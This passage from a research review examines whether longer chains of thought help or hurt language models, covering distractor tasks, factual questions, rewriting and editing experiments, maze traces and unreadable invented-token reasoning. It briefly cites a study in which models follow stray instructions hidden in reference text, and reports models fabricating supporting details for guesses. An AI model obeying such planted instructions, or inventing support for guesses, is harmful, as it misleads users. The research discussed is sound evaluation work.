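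With little or no reasoning, the models answered nearly all of the mathematical versions correctly. As Claude Opus 4's reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90% in both designs. With code as the distractor, its accuracy fell to about 80% when the reasoning length was requested, and by less when the length was natural.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped the most. With five mathematical distractors and no requested length, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. It showed no such drop when the prompt requested a length. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to 100% in both cases, possibly in part because it wrote shorter reasoning chains. With code distractors, o3 was more accurate at a higher reasoning setting, but it remained less accurate than Opus 4, even after Opus 4's accuracy had declined.

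An order to use every token might suggest to a model that the question is harder than it looks. Gema and colleagues therefore tried a milder prompt, which gave the model a token budget but said it didn't need to use it all. The Claude models still got worse with mathematical distractors, so the order can't fully explain the decline.

Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, also took four standard sets of arithmetic word problems, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant information added. None of them declined. Their chains stayed under 1,000 tokens, however, so this says little about very long reasoning. (Ghosal and colleagues' small model did decline on GSM8K, but at about 16,000 tokens.)

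The same three models lost at most about two percentage points when the distractors in the counting questions were remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the opinions of other AI models. Sonnet 4 had done worse with mathematical distractors, so for that model the harm evidently depended on what the distractors were about. The results for o4-mini and o3 don't show whether the topic matters, because both had also performed well with the mathematical distractors.

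### How two games became 26

Gema and colleagues give an example of a problem that Opus 4 got wrong. You have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% probability that they come from abroad, and a 61% probability that a particular person gave them to you. A friend thinks you are very unlikely to have more than 38 games and very likely to have an even number.

Opus 4 answered 2 with reasoning switched off. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached that answer more than once but kept returning to the percentages, which it described as "intriguing". It also treated the word "calculate" as a hint that counting wasn't enough. Its final answer was 13 × 2 = 26, which is even and below 38.

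The wrong answer, 26, comes from a percentage that the model treated as a clue and kept using in its reasoning. If longer reasoning did harm only by degrading the model's processing, there would be no particular reason for the answer to be 26. The error fits the content account, since the information that text carries to later steps can be irrelevant. A longer chain gives the model more chances to pick up an irrelevant detail and more text in which to build on it.

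The evidence from the chains is limited, though. Gema and colleagues describe this return to the distractors as a consistent pattern, but they don't report how many wrong answers came from distractors. They also couldn't check the chains of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders read them. And the 13% was in the question as well as in the chain, so it might have influenced Opus 4's answer even if the chain hadn't mentioned it. Testing this would require removing the passages about percentages from the chain and letting the model continue.

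Even with its reasoning mode off, Opus 4 wrote a short explanation before giving its answer, so the example compares a short chain of thought with a much longer one.

Another set of questions imitates famous puzzles. One describes a room of n people in which there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were again less accurate when asked to reason for longer. In their reasoning, they often named the famous puzzle and then tried to apply its usual solution.

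Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues think this happened because the distractors made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, but for o3 the only evidence for this explanation is its scores.

### Predicting grades

In another task, the models predicted 500 students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from details such as hours of study, sleep and physical activity. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), while sleep was almost no help.

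The journal version of the paper gives the correlations for Opus 4's predictions when it saw no example students. Gema and colleagues calculated them at each reasoning budget:

| Correlation with | Real grades | Predictions, reasoning off | Predictions, smallest budget | Predictions, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of study | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Hours of sleep | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
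| Hours of physical activity | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.56 | −0.52 |
| Real grades | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

With reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on study and more on sleep, and its predictions matched the real grades less well. This is better evidence than a few quoted chains of reasoning because it covers all the students. But most of the change came between no reasoning and the smallest reasoning budget. Raising the budget sixteenfold after that had much less effect, so the table mainly shows the effect of turning reasoning on, rather than of reasoning for longer.

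One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and was physically active for 9. The student's actual grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with reasoning off, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. It focused on the nine hours of activity in both reasoning chains. In the longer one, it concluded that exhaustion would hold the student back, which is plausible but made the prediction worse.

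The decline disappeared for every model except o3-mini when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students and their grades. With 16 examples, the correlation between Opus 4's predictions and study time fell only from 0.88 with reasoning off to 0.84 at the largest reasoning budget. The models now found students with similar habits and started their predictions from those students' grades.

Telling models which factor usually matters most helped less than giving them examples. When the prompt stated that study time is often the strongest predictor, most models still got worse with longer reasoning. They relied too heavily on study time and neglected the other factors.

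### Logic puzzles and the two designs

The last main task was a set of 200 logic puzzles. Five to eight people stand in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, drink and so on, and the model has to use dozens of clues to work out where one person is standing. These puzzles do need reasoning. Gema and colleagues estimate that filling in the largest grid takes about 6,400 tokens even without any mistakes.

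The two designs gave very different results here. The table shows how each model's accuracy on all the main tasks changed as its reasoning got longer. A change counts only if it is larger than 2 percentage points (or 0.05 in average error, for grades) and clearly outside the margin of error.

| Task | Length | Got worse | Got better | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Requested | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | o4-mini, Qwen3, QwQ | o3-mini, o3, R1 |
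| Counting, mathematical distractors | Natural | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, o4-mini, Qwen3, QwQ, R1 | None | o3-mini, o3 |
| Counting, code distractors | Requested | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 | Qwen3, QwQ, R1 |
| Counting, code distractors | Natural | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | None | The other seven |
| Grades, no examples | Requested | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini, R1 | Qwen3 | Sonnet 4, o4-mini, o3, QwQ |
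| Grades, no examples | Natural | Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini | None | The other seven |
| Logic puzzles | Requested | None | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, o3-mini | o4-mini, o3, Qwen3, QwQ, R1 |
| Logic puzzles | Natural | All nine | None | None |

(The paper isn't consistent about every entry. Its main text describes a pronounced decline for DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles under requested length, while its summary table and appendix treat the same result as flat or noisy.)

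When models were asked to reason at a given length, accuracy fell with longer reasoning in 10 of the 36 combinations of model and task and rose in 11. When models set their own length, it fell in 20 and rose in none. Gema and colleagues designed or picked the tasks to bring out the problem, so these counts don't show how common it is in ordinary use, but the difference between the two conditions is still informative.

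The three Claude models and o3-mini solved more logic puzzles when they had a larger reasoning budget, but each model's longer chains were less accurate than its shorter ones. If length itself caused the errors, accuracy should have fallen in both comparisons. A selection effect easily explains the difference, because chains that start badly may run longer, while a request for more reasoning applies equally to good and bad starts.

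The chains fit this explanation. The shortest went through the clues in order, while the longest contained one attempted arrangement after another and repeated doubts about earlier deductions. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that models overthink more when they choose their own length than when someone sets a budget. Sorting finished chains by length can't establish whether that is true.

The same doubt applies to the paper's most striking result, DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30%. The Claude models' results on the counting questions are stronger evidence that more reasoning can lower accuracy, because their accuracy also declined when the reasoning length was requested.

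### Questions of fact

More reasoning can also produce wrong answers by making a model more likely to guess. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models factual questions from three benchmarks without letting them look anything up. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure of the answer.

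Beyond a modest amount of reasoning, the models' accuracy hardly changed. For example, o4-mini's accuracy stayed almost the same on all three benchmarks while its reasoning became more than eight times as long. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the smallest budgets had often cut their reasoning short.

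The share of wrong answers often rose with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, it rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less, and the other 5% replaced right answers.

Whether this lowers measured accuracy depends on which questions are included. Suppose a model gets 10 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 70. With longer reasoning, it gives wrong answers to 25 of the questions it had declined. Its accuracy over all 100 questions is still 10%, but its accuracy on the questions it answers drops from 33% to 18%.

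Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 instead gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned more. On SimpleQA, this was mostly because they declined to answer questions they had previously gotten wrong. Of the questions that Grok-3 mini no longer got wrong, it declined 93% and answered 7% correctly.

Zhao and colleagues also found chains in which the model became more confident in a guess as it reasoned. Asked when a researcher had received an honour, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that it was "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details, became fairly confident, and answered 2005, which was wrong. With less reasoning, it had declined to answer. As with the 26 games, the later reasoning built on a doubtful statement from earlier in the chain.

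They support this by measuring where gpt-oss-20b's eventual wrong answer first appeared in its SimpleQA chains. On average, it appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens at high effort, although they conclude that it appeared earlier. Much more text also followed the guess at high effort, which left the model more room to argue for it.

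Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason not to expect much from longer reasoning here. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general principles, so if it didn't learn the date in training, further processing can't supply it. This explains why accuracy levels off, but doesn't by itself explain why models guess more. Reasoning could still help a model recall or combine facts it does have. On FRAMES, whose questions require several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, and nothing more at high effort.

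### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published results for the original counting, grading and puzzle tasks on models released in 2026. The closest follow-ups use other questions or older models.

For the December 2025 journal version of their paper, Gema and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 200 counting questions with more natural distractors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 still became less accurate with larger reasoning budgets, so the clumsy wording of the original questions didn't cause the decline.

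*Lost in the Noise* (2026) applies the natural-length design to four existing benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two of them and more accurate on the other two, which involve multi-step questions and customer-service tasks. With misleading distractors in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested. The pattern therefore extends well beyond counting fruit, but these results have the same selection problem.

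Reasoning can also help a model ignore distractions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether models follow stray instructions hidden in a reference text. With reasoning off, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 38% for the largest. Turning reasoning on helped some models but not others, and the paper suggests that only sufficiently capable ones benefit. It compares reasoning with no reasoning, so it doesn't show what happens as reasoning gets longer.

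It is therefore unknown whether a larger reasoning budget would still make the strongest current models miscount two pieces of fruit. A good rerun would need new questions because the originals have been public since July 2025. Gema and colleagues added a marker to help developers keep the questions out of training data, but newer models may still have been trained on them or on text about them.

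## Separating the length of reasoning from its content

Asking a model to reason for longer changes both the length and the content of its reasoning, so a change in accuracy could come from either. A cleaner experiment varies one and holds the other fixed. Wang and Reid tried to hold content fixed by looking for short and long answers that used the same method, and by rewriting existing reasoning to make it wordier.

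### The same plan at different lengths

In the first experiment, 25 models answered each question many times. Wang and Reid then paired answers by the same model that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A Qwen model judged whether the plans matched. It read the reasoning with the numbers hidden, so it had to compare methods rather than results.

Without this matching, longer answers tended to be less accurate, as in other researchers' samples. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. With matching, the difference in accuracy nearly disappeared. The table shows the accuracy of the longer answers minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, in percentage points, with margins of error in brackets. Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked the matching as a second judge.

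| Models | Plans matched by Qwen | Plans matched by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The gain in the first row seems specific to the models DeepSeek released. Models that other groups trained from the same starting point, with the same teacher and recipe, showed no gain. The result in the last row depends on the judge, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions about those models on MATH-500. One of them, Mistral-7B, scored 7.9 points higher on GSM8K with its longer answers.

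Another language model, without being told which answers were right, then sorted the extra text in the longer answers into ten types. Wang and Reid compared the pairs in which only the longer answer was right with those in which only the shorter one was. Checking was more common in the first group, for both the R1-distilled models and the independent ones, while restating and elaborating were no more common. This fits the content account, but since a check is new reasoning, it also means that the answers in a pair share a plan but not all their content.

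Comparing only chains that follow the same plan can hide the harm that longer reasoning does by changing the plan. Suppose that a model's short chains are right 90% of the time. If 80% of its long chains keep the same plan, they are also right 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the model abandons a good plan, and only 30% of these chains are right. The long chains are then right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, so the extra reasoning has lowered accuracy by 12 points. A comparison of chains with matching plans would show no difference, because it leaves out the chains that switched.

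Wang and Reid conclude that the apparent penalty for overthinking "dissolves" once the plan is fixed. They are right that bad attempts make length look harmful, and comparing attempts that share a plan removes many of those. But it also removes any harm that longer reasoning does by changing the plan. Such harm is plausible. Marjanović and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it and ends with another. The result therefore shows only that extra text has little effect on accuracy while a model keeps to the same plan.

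### The same steps in more words

For the second experiment, Wang and Reid took reasoning that four models had written on the eight datasets Jin and colleagues used. Either the model under test or Qwen3-32B rewrote each chain of reasoning in a concise and a wordy version, with the same calculations in the same order. The model under test then read the question and one version, followed by "The answer is", and had to complete the sentence.

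In one example, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles what is left. The concise version contains only the equations 6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The wordy version describes the same steps in full sentences. A model could copy the answer from either, so Wang and Reid replaced the numbers in both versions with a placeholder. The question kept its numbers, and the model had to redo the arithmetic, using the masked reasoning as a guide.

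The table gives accuracy with the wordy version minus accuracy with the concise version, in percentage points. It covers the rewrites that the Qwen judge accepted as equivalent to the original.

| Dataset | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.7 | +1.4 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | +6.9 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| MultiArith | +1.4 | +0.2 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| SVAMP | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +2.8 |
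| AQuA | 0.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Letter | +27.6 | +3.0 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| Coin | +2.6 | −2.1 | −20.6 | +16.4 |
| StrategyQA | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.3 | +5.7 |

The wordy version did better in 20 of the 32 comparisons and worse in 10. Gains were typically one to four points, but a few effects on Letter and Coin were very large, in both directions. Qwen3-30B did worse with the wordy version on six of the eight datasets.

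These numbers reflect wordiness alone only to the extent that the two versions had the same content, and both judges used to check this were biased. The Qwen judge accepted wordy rewrites more readily than concise ones. A second judge, a small statistical program that works only on arithmetic, had the opposite bias. For Qwen3-32B's rewrites of GSM8K solutions, it accepted 29% of the concise versions and 13% of the wordy ones, and the gains measured with it were generally larger. Among rewrites that both judges accepted, the gains shrank by about half. Wang and Reid also compared the Qwen judge with Claude Sonnet on 5,562 examples. The two agreed 88% of the time, but most of the rewrites were equivalent, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

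The gain also depended on which model did the rewriting. OLMo gained 0.6 points on GSM8K from its own wordy versions and 4.1 from Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B's versions were usually longer, but a stronger model may also explain the steps better.

Wang and Reid then masked the numbers more severely, and the advantage of the wordy version grew to a median of 3.24 times its earlier size. With Qwen3-4B's own rewrites of SVAMP problems, it went from 0.5 points to 22.6. They take this as a sign that the prose itself helps, and not the numbers in it. (Their paper describes both kinds of masking as replacing all the numbers, so it isn't clear what made the second more severe.)

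The toy example suggests a simpler explanation for the larger gap. Masking the numbers reduces the concise version to three lines of blanks joined by a plus, a minus and a times sign, but the wordy version still says that the boy acquires toys, gives some away and doubles the rest. The two versions no longer have the same content, so we would expect a larger gap if accuracy depends on content, and the gap is little evidence about the effect of length.

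### Padding a short solution

In a separate test, Wang and Reid compared added reasoning with added padding. They took the correct GSM8K solutions, cut them off before the last step, and had Qwen3-32B write them out at several lengths. The shortest version averaged 19 words. They padded this version to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning, and compared it with a version that had about 139 words of real reasoning. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

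| Model | Padded version minus short version | Longer reasoning minus padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Wang and Reid write that padding recovered none of the benefit. That holds for five of the six models, since the small gains for Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-4B are within the margin of error. For Mistral-7B, padding recovered 4.9 of 29.6 points, or about 17%, close to the share that counting recovered for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition problems. None of the six models is known to gain much from filler, so the test doesn't rule out that padding could recover a larger share of the benefit for other models.

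Real reasoning beat padding on every model when the two were nearly equal in length. The strict version of the added-computation account can't explain that. The workspace version could explain it if the padding disrupted the models, but there is little sign of that, since most of them did about as well with padding as without it.

Two smaller tests in the same set-up gave consistent results. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one, which hardly changes the length, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, the models were 9 to 34 points less accurate with a wrong step in the chain than with no reasoning. Cutting a model's own reasoning from 300 words to about 27 while keeping every step did not detectably lower accuracy.

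The content account also has to explain why Mistral-7B scored nearly 30 points higher with 139 words of reasoning than with 19, when both described the same steps. The two versions probably don't give a weak model the same information, because the short one leaves it to work out what each number refers to and what remains to be done, while the longer one states both. A strong model can work these out itself, and Qwen3-30B gained only one point from the longer reasoning.

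In all these rewriting tests, the model reads reasoning that someone else supplied. In a pilot, Wang and Reid checked 335 wordy rewrites and found that the model would have started every one differently. Their matched pairs avoid this problem, which is the main reason for running both experiments.

### Taking away "wait"

Budget forcing adds "Wait" to make a model continue reasoning. In 2025, two groups instead suppressed such words. They lowered the probability of each word on a list so far that the model almost never picked it and had to continue in some other way.

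Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, blocked "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "maybe" and a few others in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On six maths benchmarks, the average length fell by about a third, from 5,845 tokens to 3,954, and average accuracy hardly moved, from 41.5% to 40.9%. (These averages come from the results for each benchmark. The paper's own averages, 43.9% and 44.0%, don't match them.)

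But the model had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and its ordinary chains on AIME 2024 averaged 7,410, so many of them must have hit the limit. Blocking the words let more chains finish, which may have offset some harm to the reasoning.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used larger models and a limit of 32,768 tokens, which mostly removes this worry. QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B wrote 13% to 31% fewer tokens on three maths competitions, and their changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of six. On AIME, with 30 problems and five runs, two points is three answers out of 150, so most of these changes are probably noise.

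Smaller models did worse, with Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, since the small models learned by imitating a larger one and Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning. But the models also differ in size, so either could be the cause. Both models tested on questions about images lost accuracy on all four benchmarks. On one of them, Kimi-VL fell from 34.8% to 27.5% as its reasoning became 60% shorter.

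The models kept checking their work when the words were banned, so the maths results don't show that large models can do without checking. In one example, Qwen3-32B's ordinary chain derived essentially the same algebra five times. With the words blocked, it still rejected a false solution and tested the final numbers in both original equations. Blocking the words mostly removed repetition. This agrees with the matched pairs, in which checking made a difference but restating did not.

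These results are consistent with the strict version if accuracy happens to be flat over this range of lengths, but they make it hard to believe that the last few thousand tokens of such chains helped by adding computation. Ding and colleagues also found that inserting one "wait" into chains that had none raised the probability of another about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens. Budget forcing that adds the word once may therefore lead the model to reconsider repeatedly.

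### Deleting abandoned attempts

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, asked which feature of a chain best predicts a wrong answer. They collected 16 chains per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 competition maths problems and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each chain into a diagram of its steps and marked the steps that belonged to attempts the model had given up. The measure they settled on is

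failed-step fraction = abandoned steps / all steps.

For most models, longer chains were less accurate than shorter ones for the same question. A higher failed-step fraction was associated with wrong answers in all ten models, in both maths and science, and usually more strongly than length was. Most models were also less accurate when they spent more time reviewing earlier steps, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate on maths when it did so.

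Feng and colleagues then drew 64 chains for each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the lowest fraction. This beat a random pick by roughly 5 to 13 points, and picking the shortest chain helped less. They call this causal evidence, but they only chose among finished chains and didn't change any of them.

Their editing experiment is a better test. They took 80 wrong chains by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b and found where an abandoned attempt began and ended. The model then continued eight times from each of three versions: the chain up to the end of the failed attempt, the same text with the attempt deleted, and the same text with a short summary in its place. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

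| Model and attempt | Attempt kept | Attempt deleted | Attempt summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting a failed attempt from the text raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so the attempt evidently made the right answer less likely even after the model had abandoned it.

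Deleting a failed attempt also shortens the text, so the gain could come from removing the wrong content or from reducing the length. The summaries help a little to separate these, because they are short but still mention what the model tried. In three of the four rows, summarizing gave 81% to 92% of the gain from deleting. The harm in those rows could equally have come from the length, perhaps by spreading the model's attention over too many tokens, or from the detailed wrong working, which a summary also leaves out. In the remaining row, gpt-oss-120b's first attempt, summarizing gave only 17% of the gain, although it presumably removed most of the text. In that row, the mention of the failed idea seems to have mattered more than the number of tokens.

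Feng and colleagues could have separated the effects of length and content by replacing each failed attempt with neutral text of the same length. If accuracy stayed low, the cause would be length, and if it rose as much as it did after deletion, the cause would be content. The continuations also had no token limit, so deleting a failed attempt didn't necessarily make the final chain shorter than the original.

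Another problem is that all the edited chains had ended in wrong answers, which probably makes the gains look too large. Selecting these chains tends to select beginnings that were already likely to lead to a wrong answer, and the more of such a beginning the model keeps, the more likely it is to go wrong again. Going back to an earlier point would therefore help somewhat, whatever the deleted passage contained. Making the same edits to chains that had ended in correct answers would show how much of the gain comes from this selection.

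### Training on another maze's reasoning

Some of the strongest-looking evidence that the content of reasoning doesn't matter comes from *Beyond Semantics*, by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025). They trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, the model had to write out a search that followed A\*, a standard algorithm. A\* first explores the squares with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. The written record, or trace, lists every square the algorithm considers, with both distances.

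For some models, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the 500,000 training mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but the search trace before it came from a different maze. They also repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained language model, using 50,000 mazes and traces written in English. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

| Model and test mazes | Trained without traces | Trained on correct traces | Trained on swapped traces |
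|---|---|---|---|
| Small model A, mazes like its training mazes | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small model B, mazes like its training mazes | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Small model B, cave-like mazes | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes like its training mazes | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, cave-like mazes | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

(Model A's training mazes had no loops, and model B's had randomly placed walls.)

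Small models trained on swapped traces did as well as those trained on correct ones, or much better. A program checked the traces that the models trained on swapped traces produced, and found that none was a valid search of the given maze. The result for model B held when Valmeekam and colleagues retrained it from a different random start.

The results in the bottom half of the table are quite different. Qwen3-8B gained nothing from training on swapped traces compared with no traces, and on cave-like mazes it did 23 points worse. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised the score by 21 points, while swapped traces lowered it slightly. Training on swapped traces did greatly improve Qwen3-8B compared with its performance before any training, which is the main reason Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others. But training on paths alone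 also improved it greatly, and the comparison that matters here is between swapped traces and paths alone.

Even the results from the small models don't show that a trace's content has no effect when a model answers. The table compares models with different training, and training on traces can teach a model something that it later uses without needing the trace. Half a million searches contain a lot of information about how squares connect and how distances add up, even when each is paired with the wrong maze. To test the trace's role in answering, researchers would need to replace a trained model's trace with one it had written for another maze. If the model still found the path, the content of the trace would be irrelevant to the answer.

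Correct traces are also harder to produce, because the model has to carry out a long search without a mistake, and it often fails. The small models trained on correct traces wrote something that didn't parse as a search in about a third of cases, compared with 4% to 10% for the swapped models. The models trained on correct traces also sometimes reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a path. The swapped models may have done better partly because their traces were easier to write, so they reached the answer more often.

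An invalid trace may still contain information the model can use. The checking program tests only whether a trace is a correct A\* search, and a model could in principle store facts about its maze in a form that the program rejects. Training on randomly paired traces doesn't encourage this, but later reinforcement learning does, because it rewards whatever leads to a correct path. It raised model A's swapped version from 83.3% to 99.5%. If the traces contained no useful information, the small models might still have used the thousands of extra positions as room to compute, which would support the workspace version. Nobody has yet run the test that would decide between these explanations. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that such text can help without meaning anything to a person.

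### Reasoning in invented tokens

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) built a model whose reasoning nobody can read and tested whether the content of that reasoning mattered. They added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, with names like A, BA and AD and no initial meaning. The model writes up to 128 of these tokens before its answer. When asked how many five-digit numbers are divisible by 5 and have digits that sum to 20, it wrote a string beginning R, C, M, BA, Q and then gave the correct answer, 1,116.

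The new tokens become useful through training. At first, the model sees a question, a normal written chain of thought, a string of new tokens and the answer. The new tokens can draw on the written chain but the answer can't, so anything from the chain that helps with the answer has to pass through the new tokens. The model then learns to produce the new tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards the strings that lead to good answers.

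With this training, Qwen3-8B got 90.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. The same model with comparable training on written reasoning got 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. So most of those tokens were unnecessary, at least once a model has learned a shorter code. On AIME 2025, the new method still used 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those can be invented tokens, so the model was evidently writing out much of its working in the answer.

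The strings look like nonsense, but they don't seem to work merely as filler tokens. A version that used identical pause tokens instead, averaging 142 tokens in total, got 78.6%, below the untrained model's 82.4%. The two versions differ in both training and content, so the 12-point gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Accuracy also tended to rise as Ramji and colleagues enlarged the invented vocabulary, up to 64 tokens. A string made from a single repeated token can convey only its length, while each choice among 64 tokens can carry six bits.

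They also altered the strings while the model was answering, a test still needed for the maze models. Shuffling a string's tokens, which preserves its length and the tokens it contains, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.8 points, to 82.8%. Cutting the string off after 32 tokens lowered it by 6.0 points, and shuffling the lines of ordinary written reasoning lowered it by 11.0. The strict version predicts no change from shuffling. On the workspace version, the unfamiliar order might have disrupted the model, and this test can't rule that out. Before reinforcement learning, however, shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points. The larger drop after training would be expected if the model had learned to store more in the order of its tokens, though training may also have made it less tolerant of strings it would never write.

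## Does falling accuracy refute the pure added-computation account?

When accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, it is tempting to conclude that reasoning tokens can't be helping only by adding computation. The argument has three steps:

1. If reasoning tokens help only by adding computation, giving a model more of them never lowers its accuracy.
2. Giving a model more reasoning tokens sometimes lowers its accuracy.
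3. So reasoning tokens don't help only by adding computation.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, but the first step is doubtful because the pure account doesn't imply that the benefit of reasoning keeps growing as the reasoning gets longer. Similarly, someone who thinks exercise improves health only by strengthening the heart can still believe that too much exercise damages the heart.

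### Can a model ignore computation it doesn't need?

The best defence of the first step is that a model could ignore any computation it doesn't need. Suppose it answers correctly after 100 dots. After 1,000 dots, it could disregard the last 900 and give the same answer. Write F(n) for the best accuracy that any setting of the model's weights could achieve with n extra tokens. Then

F(n + 1) ≥ F(n),

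because one way to use n + 1 tokens is to ignore one of them. Training should also teach models to do this, since developers reward reasoning models for correct answers. If accuracy falls anyway, the extra tokens must be doing something besides adding computation, such as misleading the model.

But F(n) is the accuracy with the best possible weights, while an experiment measures f(n), the accuracy of one model with fixed weights. f(n) can never exceed F(n), but it can fall while F(n) rises. Training brings the two closer only at lengths that occur in training. A small model that normally writes about 400 tokens on a school maths problem has had little training in ignoring 16,000 tokens.

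Ignoring tokens also gets harder as they accumulate. Attention turns relevance scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so no token it can see gets a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the model needs one number from the question, and that number's score is higher by s than the score of each of n filler tokens. Leaving all other tokens aside, the number's weight is

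e^s / (e^s + n).

With s = 7, the weight is 92% with 100 filler tokens, 52% with 1,000 and 6% with 16,000. To keep it at 90%, the difference in scores would have to rise from 6.8 with 100 filler tokens to 11.9 with 16,000. A model could learn to do this, but one that hasn't will fail to retrieve the number as the filler gets longer, whatever the filler contains.

Extra processing can also lower accuracy because it sometimes introduces errors. Suppose each further round of processing makes 2% of right answers wrong and corrects 6% of wrong ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains two points in the first round. A model that starts at 90% loses 1.2 points, because it has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct. With more rounds, both approach 75%. The wording of the tokens plays no part in this example either. Accuracy on easy questions can therefore fall through processing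 alone, even when it corrects wrong answers at three times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong.

### Which declines are real?

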